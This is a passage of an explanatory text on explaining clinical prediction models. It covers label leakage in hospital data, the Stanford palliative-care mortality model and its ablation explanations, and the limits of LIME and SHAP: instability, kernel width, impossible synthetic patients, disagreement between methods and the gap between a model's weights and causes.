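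### Would a clinician recognise a bad feature?

None of the experiments in the LIME paper involved clinicians or patient data, though Ribeiro and colleagues list medicine among the fields they would like to explore in future. They tested flaws that a layperson could recognise, since it takes no training to see that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism or that snow is not part of a wolf. Likewise, the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data contradicted something that the doctors who questioned it knew well.

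Flaws in hospital data are often harder to see. A patient number would look out of place on a LIME chart, but removing it from the breast cancer data would not have removed the leak. The contest also supplied 117 unexplained numerical features calculated from each suspicious spot in an X-ray image. Using only these features, Perlich and colleagues could identify which group of records a healthy spot came from, with an AUROC of 0.87 for the group in which cancer was common. A LIME chart could have listed the features responsible, but a radiologist would have had no way to judge them.

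In another 2008 contest, teams had to find patients who had caught pneumonia in hospital. The organisers deleted the pneumonia diagnosis code from the records, but this left gaps. In *Medical Data Mining*, Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2009) estimate that the pattern of gaps alone gave an AUROC of 0.84, slightly more than the runner-up's 0.83. Their winning model reached 0.88 even without a feature that described the gaps, probably because its automatically constructed features had captured them. A doctor who saw one of those features on a chart would have to know how the organisers had edited the data to realise what was wrong.

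Billing codes can mislead because they seem like reasonable predictors. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, trained models to predict death in hospital from the diagnosis codes of the same stay. The models reached an AUROC of at least 0.97, but hospitals finalise these codes only after the patient has left or died, so the codes would not be available when a prediction was needed. Of 92 published studies that used the same public database of hospital records to predict events during a stay, 37 used such codes.

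Brain death was among the strongest predictors, and a doctor who saw it on a LIME chart would probably realise that something was wrong. Septic shock and acute respiratory failure also ranked high, but the doctor would expect both in a patient at risk of dying. The problem is when the codes were recorded, which a LIME chart does not show. The data's documentation warns that they were recorded after discharge, so a developer who read it could avoid the mistake without having to explain single predictions.

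A superficial injury to the cornea, one of the oddest features in these models, ranked 17th in one of them and may have been informative. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that staff record such minor problems when a patient is fairly stable, so the code may indicate a low risk of death. A clinician who deleted strange features, as the crowd workers did, might remove this code but keep the one for septic shock.

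Laboratory data raise a similar difficulty, because the number of tests a patient has is informative, as well as the results. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Severely ill patients, those in the fourth class of a standard scale of physical health, had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* notes that doctors often order a test because they already suspect a problem. A model may therefore learn to associate many tests with high risk, which works until the hospital changes its testing policy.

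Whether such a feature is bad depends on the purpose of the score. *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023) advises developers to consider when a model makes its predictions and how people will use them. A count of past tests may be acceptable in a yearly forecast but useless in an alarm meant to warn doctors before they suspect anything. The emergency doctor at Duke could recognise the problem with blood cultures because he had ordered them, but a doctor who sees "nine days with laboratory results" on a chart may not know who ordered the tests, or why.

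## How did Avati et al. explain a deep model's predictions?

A year after the LIME paper, Avati, Jung and colleagues (2017) at Stanford University published *Improving Palliative Care with Deep Learning*. The paper describes a deep network that estimates whether a patient will die in the next 3 to 12 months. They explain high scores by ablation: they remove one piece of information from the patient's record and measure how far the score falls.

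### A model to find patients for palliative care

According to registry figures that Avati and colleagues cite, 7% to 8% of patients admitted to US hospitals need palliative care, but fewer than half of them get it. Doctors may fail to refer a patient because they are too optimistic, short of time or inclined to continue the current treatment. Palliative care teams could look for these patients, but they have too few staff to read every new patient's chart. Avati's group at Stanford wanted a program to do the first screening.

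The criteria for needing palliative care are hard to state exactly, so the group trained the model to predict death instead. They chose deaths at least 3 months ahead because a team needs time to arrange care. They set the limit at 12 months because longer forecasts are less accurate and staff should help the most urgent cases first. Robbins (2020), in *How AI Is Beginning To Contribute To the End of Life Conversation*, quotes group member Nigam Shah on the weakness of this proxy. He wanted the label "Will benefit from palliative care", but the model predicts "Will die". Avati, Jung and colleagues (2018), in *Improving palliative care with deep learning*, the journal version of the 2017 paper, add that patients having painful treatment meant to cure them, such as a bone marrow transplant, can also need palliative care.

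Stanford's adult and children's hospitals had records of about 2 million patients, and 221,284 of them met the study's conditions, which included a long enough history. About 7% of these patients died in the 3-to-12-month window. For each patient, the researchers picked one date and divided the year before it into four periods, the latest covering 30 days and the earliest about six months. They counted how often each diagnosis, procedure, prescription and visit code appeared in each period. Each code's count in each period is a separate feature, so three entries for lung cancer last month and two eight months ago make two features.

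The researchers added age, sex, race, ethnicity and summary figures, such as the largest number of codes on a single day. After they dropped features that occurred in 100 patients or fewer, 13,654 were left. The average patient has nonzero values for only 74 of them. The model uses no laboratory results, vital signs or doctors' notes. The features go into a network with 18 hidden layers of 512 units each and about 11 million weights.

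The researchers tested the model on 22,134 patients whose records they had not used for training. Average precision, in the second row of the table, summarizes precision across all levels of recall.

| Measure | All test patients | Patients in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Average precision | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Recall when precision is 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.32 |

The last row describes a strict threshold, at which nine out of ten flagged patients die within the window. Of the 1,606 test patients who died, the model would flag about 546. It would also flag about 61 who survived. This threshold suits a small team with little time to review false alarms, but it would miss the other 1,060 or so patients who died.

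The test also left out some of the people a hospital would have to screen. The researchers knew when each patient had died and chose a prediction date at least three months earlier, so nobody in the data died within three months of the prediction. A hospital cannot exclude such patients because it doesn't know in advance who they are. The model may well give them high scores too, but Avati and colleagues did not test this.

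To check the proxy, the palliative care team read the charts of a random sample of 50 patients above the strict threshold. They judged all 50 suitable for referral on the date of the prediction, including those who lived for more than a year. This supports using predicted death as a proxy, at least for patients with very high scores. But the sample included no patients with low scores, so it could not show how many people with palliative needs the model misses. It also doesn't show how often the same reviewers would have approved a referral for any seriously ill patient.

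### The case for explaining single decisions

Avati and colleagues argue that better predictions often require larger and more complex models, which are harder to interpret. It may be impossible to explain a very deep network as a whole, but users often want to know only why it made a particular prediction. Practitioners need to trust a model's decisions before they feel comfortable acting on them, and seeing the reasons for them helps build that trust.

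This is close to the argument for LIME, which the paper cites, and it has the same weakness, which is that the model may not deserve the trust. The claim about what users want also fits the intensive care doctors in Toronto better than the users of TREWS.

In 2018 Avati and colleagues wrote that trust matters when the stakes are high, for instance when a model makes a clinical decision automatically. At Stanford, a palliative care doctor always looks at the patient's history before deciding on a consultation, so the explanation only has to give her enough reason to open the chart. A misleading explanation might then waste a few minutes of her time, but it could do more harm if it looked so absurd that she skipped a patient who needed help.

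Avati et al. also suggested that explanations could reveal when a model is going out of date. If the explanations stop making sense, the hospital's patients may have changed since the training data was collected. A hospital can also detect this by comparing predictions with deaths, but with this model it has to wait up to a year for the outcomes. Strange explanations could give an earlier warning, although Avati et al. report no test of this idea.

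### Deleting a code from the record

Avati et al. mainly wanted to explain high scores, and they looked for the reasons among the things the patient's record contains. The reasons for a low score would be a long list of diseases the patient does not have. The researchers rejected the usual kind of perturbation, which changes features up or down and measures the effect on the score. Under that method, adding a brain cancer code would greatly raise the predicted risk. That may be true of the model in general, but it doesn't help to explain the score of a patient who has no brain cancer.

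Avati and colleagues also apply this criticism to the techniques in the LIME paper. The criticism is correct for LIME's default software for tabular data, but not for the original algorithm, which only removes findings.

Their own procedure works as follows:

1. Delete every occurrence of one code from the patient's record, for example a diagnosis of bladder cancer.
2. Build all the features again from the shortened record.
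3. Run the network on the new features and subtract the new probability from the original one. The difference is the influence of that code.
4. Restore the code and repeat the process with the next one.
5. Set the patient's age to zero and record the fall in the score. Do the same after changing the patient's sex.
6. List the five largest influences in each category: diagnoses, procedures, drugs, encounters (visits and other contacts with the hospital) and demographic facts.

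The second step keeps the features consistent with one another. Suppose a code appears in three of the four periods. Deleting it sets three counts to zero and lowers the total number of codes, the number of different codes and perhaps the count for the busiest day. If the program changed only one count, the other features would still reflect the deleted code.

Ablation needs one run of the network per code, so an average patient requires a few dozen runs, compared with thousands for LIME. Unlike LIME, it uses no random samples, so it gives the same result every time, and no surrogate model that might approximate the network poorly. Each influence measures exactly how much deleting one code changes the network's output.

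What the measurement means for the patient is less clear. Avati and colleagues describe it as the change in probability if the patient did not have the diagnosis, all else being equal. But deleting a bladder cancer code leaves the operation, the scans and the chemotherapy in the record, so the network scores a patient who was treated for bladder cancer without having it. Setting the age to zero creates an even stranger record. Every patient in the data needed at least a year of history, so the training data can have included hardly any patients under the age of one, and certainly none with a history of prostate cancer.

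### The two published explanations

The paper includes explanations for two randomly chosen patients with high scores: an 81-year-old who died within the window, and a false positive who was still alive a year later. The table shows the main entries.

| Category | Patient who died (score 0.946) | Influence | Patient who survived (score 0.909) | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | History of bladder cancer | 0.0051 | Cancer that had spread to the liver | 0.1299 |
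| Diagnosis | History of prostate cancer | 0.0019 | Cancer of the rectum | 0.1254 |
| Procedure | Pathology consultation during surgery | 0.0017 | Imaging of the leg | 0.0502 |
| Drug | None listed | – | Darbepoetin alfa, for anaemia | 0.0619 |
| Encounter | 21 scan encounters | 0.0012 | 19 scan encounters | 0.2239 |
| Demographic | Age 81 | 0.0010 | None listed | – |
| Sum of all listed influences | 15 entries | 0.0187 | 19 entries | 0.8624 |

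For the patient who died, deleting the most influential code lowers the score from 0.946 to 0.941. All 15 influences add up to less than 0.02, so the list does not explain why the model predicted a 95% risk for him when only 7% of patients die. He had spent 60 days of the year in hospital, but that entry has an influence of 0.0004. Changing his age from 81 to zero lowers the score by 0.001.

A doctor who saw this list might doubt the score, although it was right. The list for the survivor looks far more convincing. Deleting either of the two cancer diagnoses would lower that score by about 0.13, and rectal cancer that has spread to the liver is a good medical reason to expect an early death. The palliative care team might well have wanted to see this patient anyway. But a doctor who thought large influences made a prediction more reliable would have trusted the wrong prediction more than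 the right one.

The number of scan encounters influenced the survivor's prediction most, more than either cancer diagnosis. The paper does not define a scan encounter. If it means imaging, the number may mainly reflect that the doctor's colleagues were worried enough to order 19 scans, much as the number of laboratory tests reflects what doctors already suspect. The patient who died had two more scan encounters, but their influence was only 0.0012, while the survivor's was nearly 190 times as large.

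Other entries would puzzle a clinician too. Loratadine, a hay fever medicine, influences the survivor's score more than fever or a low platelet count does. Several entries are summary figures, such as the variance in the number of codes per day. Nobody entered these figures in the record, so they can't be deleted as easily as a diagnosis, and the paper does not explain how the researchers removed them.

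The two versions of the paper also use different units for influence. In 2018 Avati and colleagues define it as the fall in the logarithm of the probability, but they print the same numbers as in 2017. Removing the survivor's scan encounters would lower the score to 0.69 under the 2017 definition and to 0.73 under the 2018 definition. The order of the reasons is the same under both.

### Redundant evidence

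The influences for the patient who died are probably tiny because his record contained the same evidence many times over. A serious illness leaves diagnosis codes, scans, operations, prescriptions and long hospital stays in the record. If one of these is removed, the others keep the score high.

Suppose a patient has two findings and the model predicts a risk of 0.90. With either finding alone, the predicted risk would be 0.89, and with neither it would be 0.10. The table compares ablation with SHAP and with LIME, which uses the same weights as before (1, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/16).

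| Method | Contribution of each finding | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| LIME | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| SHAP | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The two findings together raise the risk by 0.80. Ablation accounts for only 0.02 of this, because removing one finding leaves the other in place. SHAP divides the whole 0.80 equally between them. LIME's result lies between those two, and its formula fits the model badly, giving a risk of 0.69 for a patient with neither finding when the model gives 0.10.

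As with the fever and the cough, the best method depends on the question. If one of the findings turns out to be a clerical error, the doctor needs ablation, which shows that the score hardly changes without that finding. If she wants to know why the patient's risk is 90% and not 10%, SHAP gives the better answer, because ablation's two influences of 0.01 would wrongly suggest that neither finding matters.

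Deleting related codes together might solve part of the problem. If the program removed every cancer-related code at once, including those for operations and scans, the score of the patient who died might fall a lot. But someone would have to decide which codes belong together. Neither version of the paper reports such a test.

The scale of the scores explains only a small part of the difference between the two patients. A change in the log-odds hardly moves a probability that is already close to 1, but even in log-odds the largest influence is about 0.1 for the patient who died and 1.5 for the survivor, a fifteenfold difference. Redundancy is the more likely cause, though only a test that deletes groups of codes could confirm it.

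### What clinicians at Stanford saw

Avati and colleagues conclude that their explanations help practitioners feel confident acting on the model's recommendations. They report no test in which clinicians saw the explanations, and the review of 50 charts assessed which patients the model selected, not the explanations for those selections.

The pilot's main user seems to have worked without explanations. The Stanford Medicine magazine article *Compassionate intelligence* describes how Stephanie Harman, a palliative care doctor and co-author of the paper, used a second version of the tool. Every morning she received an email listing newly admitted patients with a predicted risk of 90% or more, without their names or the reasons they were on the list. Harman read their records and decided for herself who needed palliative care. On a typical day she discussed two or three of the patients with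 the doctors treating them, and she found the list helpful.

The article also mentions that the model wrongly put a patient on the list because someone had ordered an MRI scan under the code for a brain tumour, although the doctor later wrote "No brain tumor" in the record. Ablation would probably have ranked the tumour code near the top, and a doctor who knew the scan result could have dismissed the flag at once. Reading the chart would reveal the same error but take longer.

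*A framework for making predictive models useful in practice* (Jung, Kashyap and colleagues, 2020) describes a different kind of model that the group built later. It uses gradient-boosted trees with 63,043 features and is no easier to follow than the network. In 2019 an experienced palliative care nurse read the charts of new patients in random order and judged whether it would be surprising if each patient died within 12 months. For 178 patients, the model's scores predicted the nurse's judgments with an AUROC of 0.86. This was a better test of the proxy than the review of 50 charts because it included low-risk patients and the nurse did not see the model's scores.

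Jung and colleagues asked how much the predictions would achieve in practice. The model was meant to prompt advance care planning, a conversation about what a seriously ill patient wants from treatment. About nine patients a day entered the general medicine service, and the nurse's answers suggest that two or three of them needed such a conversation. If staff have time for only one, correctly flagging the others brings no benefit, and explaining the scores would not give staff more time.

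In the winter of 2019–20, Stanford tried a daily email to doctors on the general wards. The email named patients at high risk of dying within a year but left out the probabilities. Ron Li, a project leader, told Robbins that the probabilities were not accurate enough and that clinicians could not interpret them properly. Samantha Wang, a hospital doctor, noticed that a man in his 40s with a viral infection kept appearing on the list. She thought he had about an even chance of doing well in a year's time and wondered, "Why him?", but the email gave no reasons. Because his name kept coming up, she asked him whether he would accept intensive care again if it meant more time, and he said yes.

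Wang might have learned from ablation that the man's heart condition or his many drugs had raised the score. Or she might have gotten a list of influences close to zero, as happened with the patient who died.

From July 2020 the hospital used a flag in the record system instead of an email. Li, Smith and colleagues (2022) explain in *Using AI to Empower Collaborative Team Workflows* that doctors, occupational therapists and other staff saw the same flag beside a high-risk patient's name, with a prompt to record a conversation about the patient's wishes. The hospital again left out the probability. By January 2022 the model had flagged 2,627 of 11,881 hospital stays. In an earlier test, 60% of the patients it flagged died within 12 months. Staff aimed to record a conversation for 10% of the flagged stays and kept to that rate.

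Li and colleagues thought that staff did not need to know the exact risk. Doctors often told them that the flag added nothing new, yet many had not held the conversation. The flag helped by giving the team a shared reason to start it. *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy* reports a similar pattern in an experiment with hypothetical patients. Physicians recommended advance care planning in 82% of cases before they saw a machine-learning prediction, and only 1.3% of recommendations changed afterwards. When doctors already agree that a patient needs the conversation, an explanation of the score can add little.

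The hospital did show reasons for the predictions of another model, Epic's Deterioration Index. This logistic regression uses 31 measurements to flag patients who may soon need intensive care, and its display shows how much each measurement contributed. Li and colleagues considered this particularly helpful when a prediction conflicted with a clinician's judgement, because the clinician could check for values that were wrong or out of date. They do not report how often clinicians did this.

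To build trust in both models, the team showed clinicians test results from Stanford's own patients, asked them whether they agreed with the predictions, and shared stories of patients who had benefited. The hospital's cancer clinics used a separate model. According to Stanford Medicine's *Use of Machine Learning, EHR Design and Reporting to Increase Advance Care* (2023), doctors in two of these clinics received weekly emails that grouped patients by predicted survival, such as 6 to 12 months. At first, training and a standard form did little to increase the number of recorded conversations, but the number rose as the hospital introduced care coaches, people without clinical qualifications who telephoned patients and discussed everything except the prognosis.

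Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022), in *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, later audited the model behind the hospital flag, by then a gradient-boosted tree model with 13,189 features. They showed its accuracy and calibration, overall and for different groups of patients, to the clinicians responsible for deciding whether to use it. All ten who answered a survey said that the model's performance, overall and for subgroups, would affect their decision, and nine said the same about calibration. But the clinicians also co-authored the audit, and they were not asked in the survey to compare this information with reasons for individual scores.

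## Are local explanations faithful and stable?

The reasons listed beside a patient's risk score may not be the ones the model used, and the list may change if the software runs again. A doctor who reads the list will probably assume that it is both accurate and repeatable. Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. Stability is whether the explanation stays the same when the method runs again or the patient's data change slightly. An explanation can be stable without being faithful. For example, a program that printed "age" and "blood pressure" for every patient would be perfectly stable, but its lists would often be wrong.

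LIME's explanations can be unfaithful or unstable for several separate reasons, some of which also affect SHAP. Fixing one of these problems often does not help with the others.

### Random samples

LIME generates synthetic patients at random, so a second run produces slightly different weights. If two features have nearly equal weights, this variation can reverse their order or drop one from a chart that shows only the top few features.

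In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) tested LIME on artificial data whose structure they knew. Three of the eight features sorted the cases into six groups, and the right answer depended on a different set of three features in each group. The researchers trained a collection of decision trees on the data, took one case from each group and ran LIME 100 times on it. LIME's top three features varied between runs. In about half of the groups, LIME also tended to pick the features that had sorted the cases and to miss those that mattered within the group.

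LIME's explanations are stable for some models. When Zhang and colleagues used LIME to explain predictions about two criminal defendants 50 times each, it selected the same five features almost every time.

*ITL-LIME* (2025) compares the feature lists from repeated runs by dividing the number of features two lists share by the number of distinct features across both. Two lists of six features with five in common would score 5/7, or 0.71. In one test with a deep network, standard LIME scored 0.79.

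Users can make reruns identical by fixing the random seed, the number that starts the sampling, as *Green LIME* (2025) points out. This costs nothing, but it only hides the problem, because another seed might produce another list. Other remedies reduce the variation:

- **More samples.** Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) prove in *Explaining the Explainer* that, for a linear model, the random error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many runs of the model.
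- **Repeated explanations.** *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) describes running LIME 20 times for each case. In a study of liver disease, Alalawi (2026), in *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, needed about 0.07 seconds per explanation, so 20 would take 1.4 seconds. For the large image network that Ribeiro and colleagues explained in ten minutes, 20 would take more than three hours.
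- **A stability index.** The software reruns the explanation and reports how much it varies. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) proposes an index that needs few runs for LIME and SHAP. On a diabetes dataset, SHAP was perfectly stable because its values hardly varied. An index can warn a hospital about an unreliable chart but doesn't improve it.
- **Deterministic variants.** D-LIME fits its formula to real cases instead of random ones, so it always gives the same answer. In the tests in *ITL-LIME*, it matched the model less closely than the new method proposed there, which adds real cases from a related dataset. Either way the software needs access to real records, and a patient with a rare illness may have few close neighbours.

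*Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME's variants, notes that those that improve one property tend to worsen another. For example, a more stable variant may require more computing time.

### The size of the neighbourhood

Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, with enough samples, LIME's default implementation for tabular data converges to fixed feature weights. These weights may still describe the model poorly because they depend on the kernel width, which determines how much distant samples count.

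In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg tested LIME on a score equal to 10 times the first feature minus 10 times the second, with eight other features that had no effect. With a kernel width of 1, LIME gave the first two features weights of about 11.4 and −4.1, although they matter equally. With a width of 0.53, the second feature's weight dropped to zero. The first feature stayed in the explanation, so the kernel was not simply too narrow to work. This experiment weighted samples by their true distance from the case, while the default software weights them by how many features fall in a different bin from the case.

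A feature can disappear like this because LIME compares invented patients inside the real patient's bin with those outside it. Suppose a model's average score is 10% for people in the lowest quarter of a measurement, 20% in either middle quarter and 30% in the top quarter. If all invented patients count equally, the measurement gets a weight of 20 − (10 + 20 + 30)/3 = 0 for a real patient in a middle quarter, although it can change the score by 20 percentage points. The higher and lower scores outside the bin cancel out. If invented patients are instead weighted by their true distance from the real patient, changing the kernel width changes how much the higher and lower scores count, so it can create or remove such a cancellation.

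*s-LIME* widened the kernel from 0.75 to 100 on a wine dataset, which changed the order of the features. Zhang and colleagues found that a smaller neighbourhood can help. When they drew samples ten times closer to a case in one of the groups where LIME had failed, LIME found the three features that mattered there. But the formula with two features shows that a narrower kernel can also hide something important.

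No clinical fact determines the right width. A doctor may want to know how the score would change if the patient's creatinine were slightly lower, or why this patient scores higher than most others, and the best width for one question may be wrong for the other. A hospital could compute the explanation at several widths and show only the reasons that appear in all of them, but this multiplies the computing time and may leave some charts with almost no reasons.

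The boundaries between bins can also make explanations unstable. If a smooth model has average scores of 30%, 20%, 12% and 10% in the four quarters of systolic blood pressure, from the lowest pressures to the highest, the boundary between the lowest two quarters might be 110. For a patient with a pressure of 109, the chart would then show a weight of +0.16 for low blood pressure, if all samples count equally. If the next reading is 111, the patient moves into the second quarter and the weight falls to +0.03, even though the model's score may hardly have changed.

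Explanation methods for images can be just as sensitive. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) cites a report that the stability of explanations in medical imaging fell by as much as 53% when researchers added 10% noise to the input. Some of this instability may come from the models, because a faithful explanation has to change if the model's behaviour changes sharply between two similar patients.

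### Patients who do not exist

The kidneys remove creatinine and urea from the blood, so both usually rise when the kidneys fail. LIME and common versions of SHAP vary the two separately, as they do haemoglobin and haematocrit, which creates artificial patients with kidney failure according to one test and healthy kidneys according to the other.

In a simplified example, every patient in the training data has either two normal results or two raised ones. Three models give each of these patients the same score, but their scores differ for the patients with one normal and one raised result that the explanation software invents. The last two rows show the contributions SHAP assigns to the results of a patient with both raised, compared with a patient with neither raised.

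| Creatinine and urea | Model that uses only creatinine | Model that uses both equally | Model that is erratic on mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both normal | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Both raised | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Only creatinine raised | 30% | 20% | 70% |
| Only urea raised | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| SHAP for creatinine | +20 points | +10 points | +40 points |
| SHAP for urea | 0 | +10 points | −20 points |

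LIME gives the same contributions if it weights the four records equally. The models have identical accuracy and calibration on patients like those in the training data, so no test on such patients could tell them apart. Yet the erratic model's chart shows raised urea as a sign of lower risk. The chart describes the calculation correctly, but that entry depends entirely on the 70% score for a kind of patient that never occurred. In real hospitals, some mismatches between urea and creatinine do occur. Dehydration, for example, often raises urea more than creatinine. The training data will include fewer such patients, so the model's scores for them are less reliable.

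In *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, Wang, Song and Wang (2026) warn that SHAP can divide credit arbitrarily between creatinine and eGFR, an estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood, or between systolic and mean blood pressure. Laboratories usually calculate eGFR from creatinine, so software that changes only one of them creates an inconsistent record.

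One remedy is to fill in missing values from patients who resemble the real one. If urea is raised, the software then fills in a raised creatinine too, which avoids creating mismatched patients. But with the model that uses only creatinine, this version of SHAP would give urea half the credit, although urea has no effect on the score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites two earlier papers that demonstrate this flaw.

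The software could also combine the two tests into one entry called "kidney function", which would contribute +20 points in all three models. That is probably the most sensible chart for a doctor who wants a quick overview. But she could no longer see which of the two results the model had used, which she would need to know if one of them were a laboratory error.

### Disagreement between methods

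Different explanation methods can give different reasons for the same score, even without random variation. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at technology and finance companies, and 21 said they had often seen methods disagree. They minded most when methods differed on the top features, their order or the direction of their effects. They did not expect the numbers to match, because LIME and SHAP measure different things.

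Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four methods that use a model's gradients, which show how the output responds to tiny changes in each input. They used data on criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. To limit random variation, they used enough samples for the results to settle, or far more than usual. For a neural network that scored defendants on seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants.

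The disagreement was greater for the loan data, which had 20 features, and greater still for the news articles. It also tended to be greater for the neural network than for logistic regression. But LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed well on photographs, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation).

Krishna and colleagues report a separate online survey in which people who work with explanation methods chose between conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, participants relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

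None of these datasets was clinical, but later studies have compared methods on medical data. Alalawi trained five kinds of model to classify 615 people as blood donors or as patients with one of three stages of liver disease, using age, sex and ten blood tests. For each model and stage, the study compared SHAP's five most important features with LIME's.

| Model | Average number of shared features, out of 5 | Lowest number for any stage |
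|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.50 | 1 |
| Support vector machine | 3.00 | 2 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 3.50 | 3 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 3.75 | 3 |
| Random forest (many averaged trees) | 4.00 | 4 |

Two lists of five features drawn at random from 12 would share 2.1 on average, so the result for logistic regression is little better than chance. But the comparison overstates the disagreement between the methods, because the SHAP lists were averages over 50 people and all four classes, while each LIME list described one typical person in one class. A feature that matters little on average can still matter a lot for one patient. Alalawi also did not rerun LIME to find out how much of the difference was random.

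Two other studies from 2026 reached opposite results on whether explanation methods agree. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* compared SHAP, LIME and permutation importance, which shuffles one feature among patients and measures the loss of accuracy. The highest correlation between any two methods was 0.11. In *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis*, SHAP and LIME both had the heart's pumping capacity, diabetes and age as their top three features. Methods probably agree more easily when a few features dominate a model than when many features have similar importance.

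*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree, with a setting that controls how much weight agreement gets. This would spare clinicians contradictory charts. But it changes the model itself, so developers would have to retest how well it predicts. Agreement also does not guarantee fidelity, since two methods can make the same mistake if both rely on artificial patients whose features don't fit together.

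### What feature contributions cannot show

Better software cannot remove every weakness of local explanations. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a limit for methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, as SHAP does. Completeness, also called local accuracy, means that the baseline and the contributions add up to the patient's score. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's contribution is the same as it would be in a model with that feature alone.

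The proof also needs two assumptions:

- The feature can take a range of values around the patient's own, and some baseline patients have values outside the range of interest.
- The family of possible models is flexible enough to include functions made of straight pieces that behave one way near the patient and another way elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models do not.

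Under these conditions, knowing only a feature's contribution does not let someone predict reliably better than guessing how the score responds when that feature changes near the patient's value. This is because the family contains a model for every combination of contribution and local behaviour.

Suppose two models predict risk from potassium alone. Both give a risk of 20% for a patient whose potassium is 5.0, and both average 10% over the baseline patients, so SHAP must assign potassium a contribution of +10 percentage points in each. The first model gives 18% at a potassium of 4.8 and 22% at 5.2, while the second gives 22% at 4.8 and 18% at 5.2. The patient's SHAP charts are identical, but lowering the potassium to 4.8 would reduce the first model's score and raise the second's.

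A rule for reading these contributions that has a sensitivity of 80% can have a specificity of at most 20%, which is no better than random guessing. A user therefore needs to know more about the model before drawing such a conclusion from a SHAP chart. These figures describe the worst case over the whole family of models, so the theorem does not imply that every chart misleads.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary models, training ten neural networks on each of five tables and three collections of images, none of which came from patients' records. They checked whether the explanations showed which way a feature moved the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP was close to guessing in almost every test. LIME, which lacks completeness and so is not covered by the theorem, sometimes did much better on the tables but failed on the images. The researchers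 ran LIME without bins and with samples close to each case, so its better results may not apply to charts made with the software's default settings.

The researchers' own remedy is to change the inputs and rerun the model, so a doctor who wants to know how a lower potassium value would affect the score can have the software test it. The number of runs needed depends on how steeply the score can change. In one example, the slope is at most 1. If changing a feature by up to 0.05 can move the score by 0.01, five random trials would detect the effect 92% of the time, by the paper's formula. For ten features that change together, the researchers estimate about 20,000 runs.

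Avati and colleagues' ablation and the stars in TREWS are direct tests of this kind. They avoid the ambiguity of SHAP's contributions, but each covers only the changes that someone chose to test. If the software changes creatinine and leaves urea alone, it may also be testing a combination of values that no real patient has.

### Fidelity to the model and truth about the patient

Even a chart that matched the model perfectly could be wrong about the patient, because the model could be wrong. It would still be useful, because a doctor who saw that asthma lowered the predicted risk of death from pneumonia could question the score.

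In *Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data*, Rai, He and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to predict lung cancer from the records of British general practices. They trained one version of each model on 6,730 patients with cancer and as many without, and another on a dataset of the same size with only 82 cancer patients, in line with the true rate of 0.6%. They then used LIME and SHAP to explain both versions' scores for the same 100 patients. Fewer than 10% of the top ten features held the same rank for both versions, whichever method they used and for all three kinds of model.

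The models had learned different things, so faithful explanations of them ought to differ, although Rai and colleagues see this as a weakness of the explanation methods. In the boosted tree model trained on equal numbers, the predicted risk rose steadily with age, as it does in the population. In the version trained with 82 cancer patients, it went up and down erratically, and a faithful explanation should show that.

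The model with the more sensible pattern still greatly overstated the risk for ordinary patients, because half of its training patients had cancer. This error would show up in a calibration test but not in a list of plausible reasons.

Equally accurate models can also rely on different features. Alalawi's five models each classified 94% to 95% of the test patients correctly. The three tree models ranked the features in nearly the same order, with correlations of at least 0.92, but their rankings correlated at only 0.52 to 0.64 with those of the other two models. Each ranking may be faithful to its own model, but the rankings cannot all correctly describe liver disease.

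Agreement between SHAP and LIME has similar limits. Both ranked cholinesterase, an enzyme made by the liver, among the main features for cirrhosis in the tree models. This suggests that the models use cholinesterase. A clinical study that Alalawi cites provides better evidence about the disease. In that study, a low level of the enzyme identified cirrhosis with a sensitivity of 98.7% and a specificity of 80.3%.

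Researchers cited by Krishna and colleagues have also shown that people can build models whose explanations mislead.

### Weights and causes

Chemotherapy and steroids raised one patient's readmission score, but a factor that contributes to a score does not necessarily cause the outcome.

Alalawi also used a method that searches for changes to a patient's blood test results that would make the model predict a different stage. For one patient, the prediction changed from cirrhosis to hepatitis, a less advanced stage, when the method greatly raised albumin, a protein made by the liver, and also raised AST and GGT, two enzymes that usually indicate liver damage when high. But AST and GGT normally fall as the liver recovers, and an infusion could raise albumin without repairing the liver. Alalawi warns that these changes describe the model's boundaries between stages and are not treatment goals.

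The distinction is easy to miss when doctors can control the feature. Wang and colleagues write that SHAP has identified targets that anaesthetists can modify during surgery. SHAP can show that a model relies on blood pressure or the choice of drug, but doctors may have chosen that drug because the patient was already frail. The drug would then predict complications without causing them. To find out whether a different drug would help, researchers need a study designed to measure the drug's effect, ideally a randomised trial.

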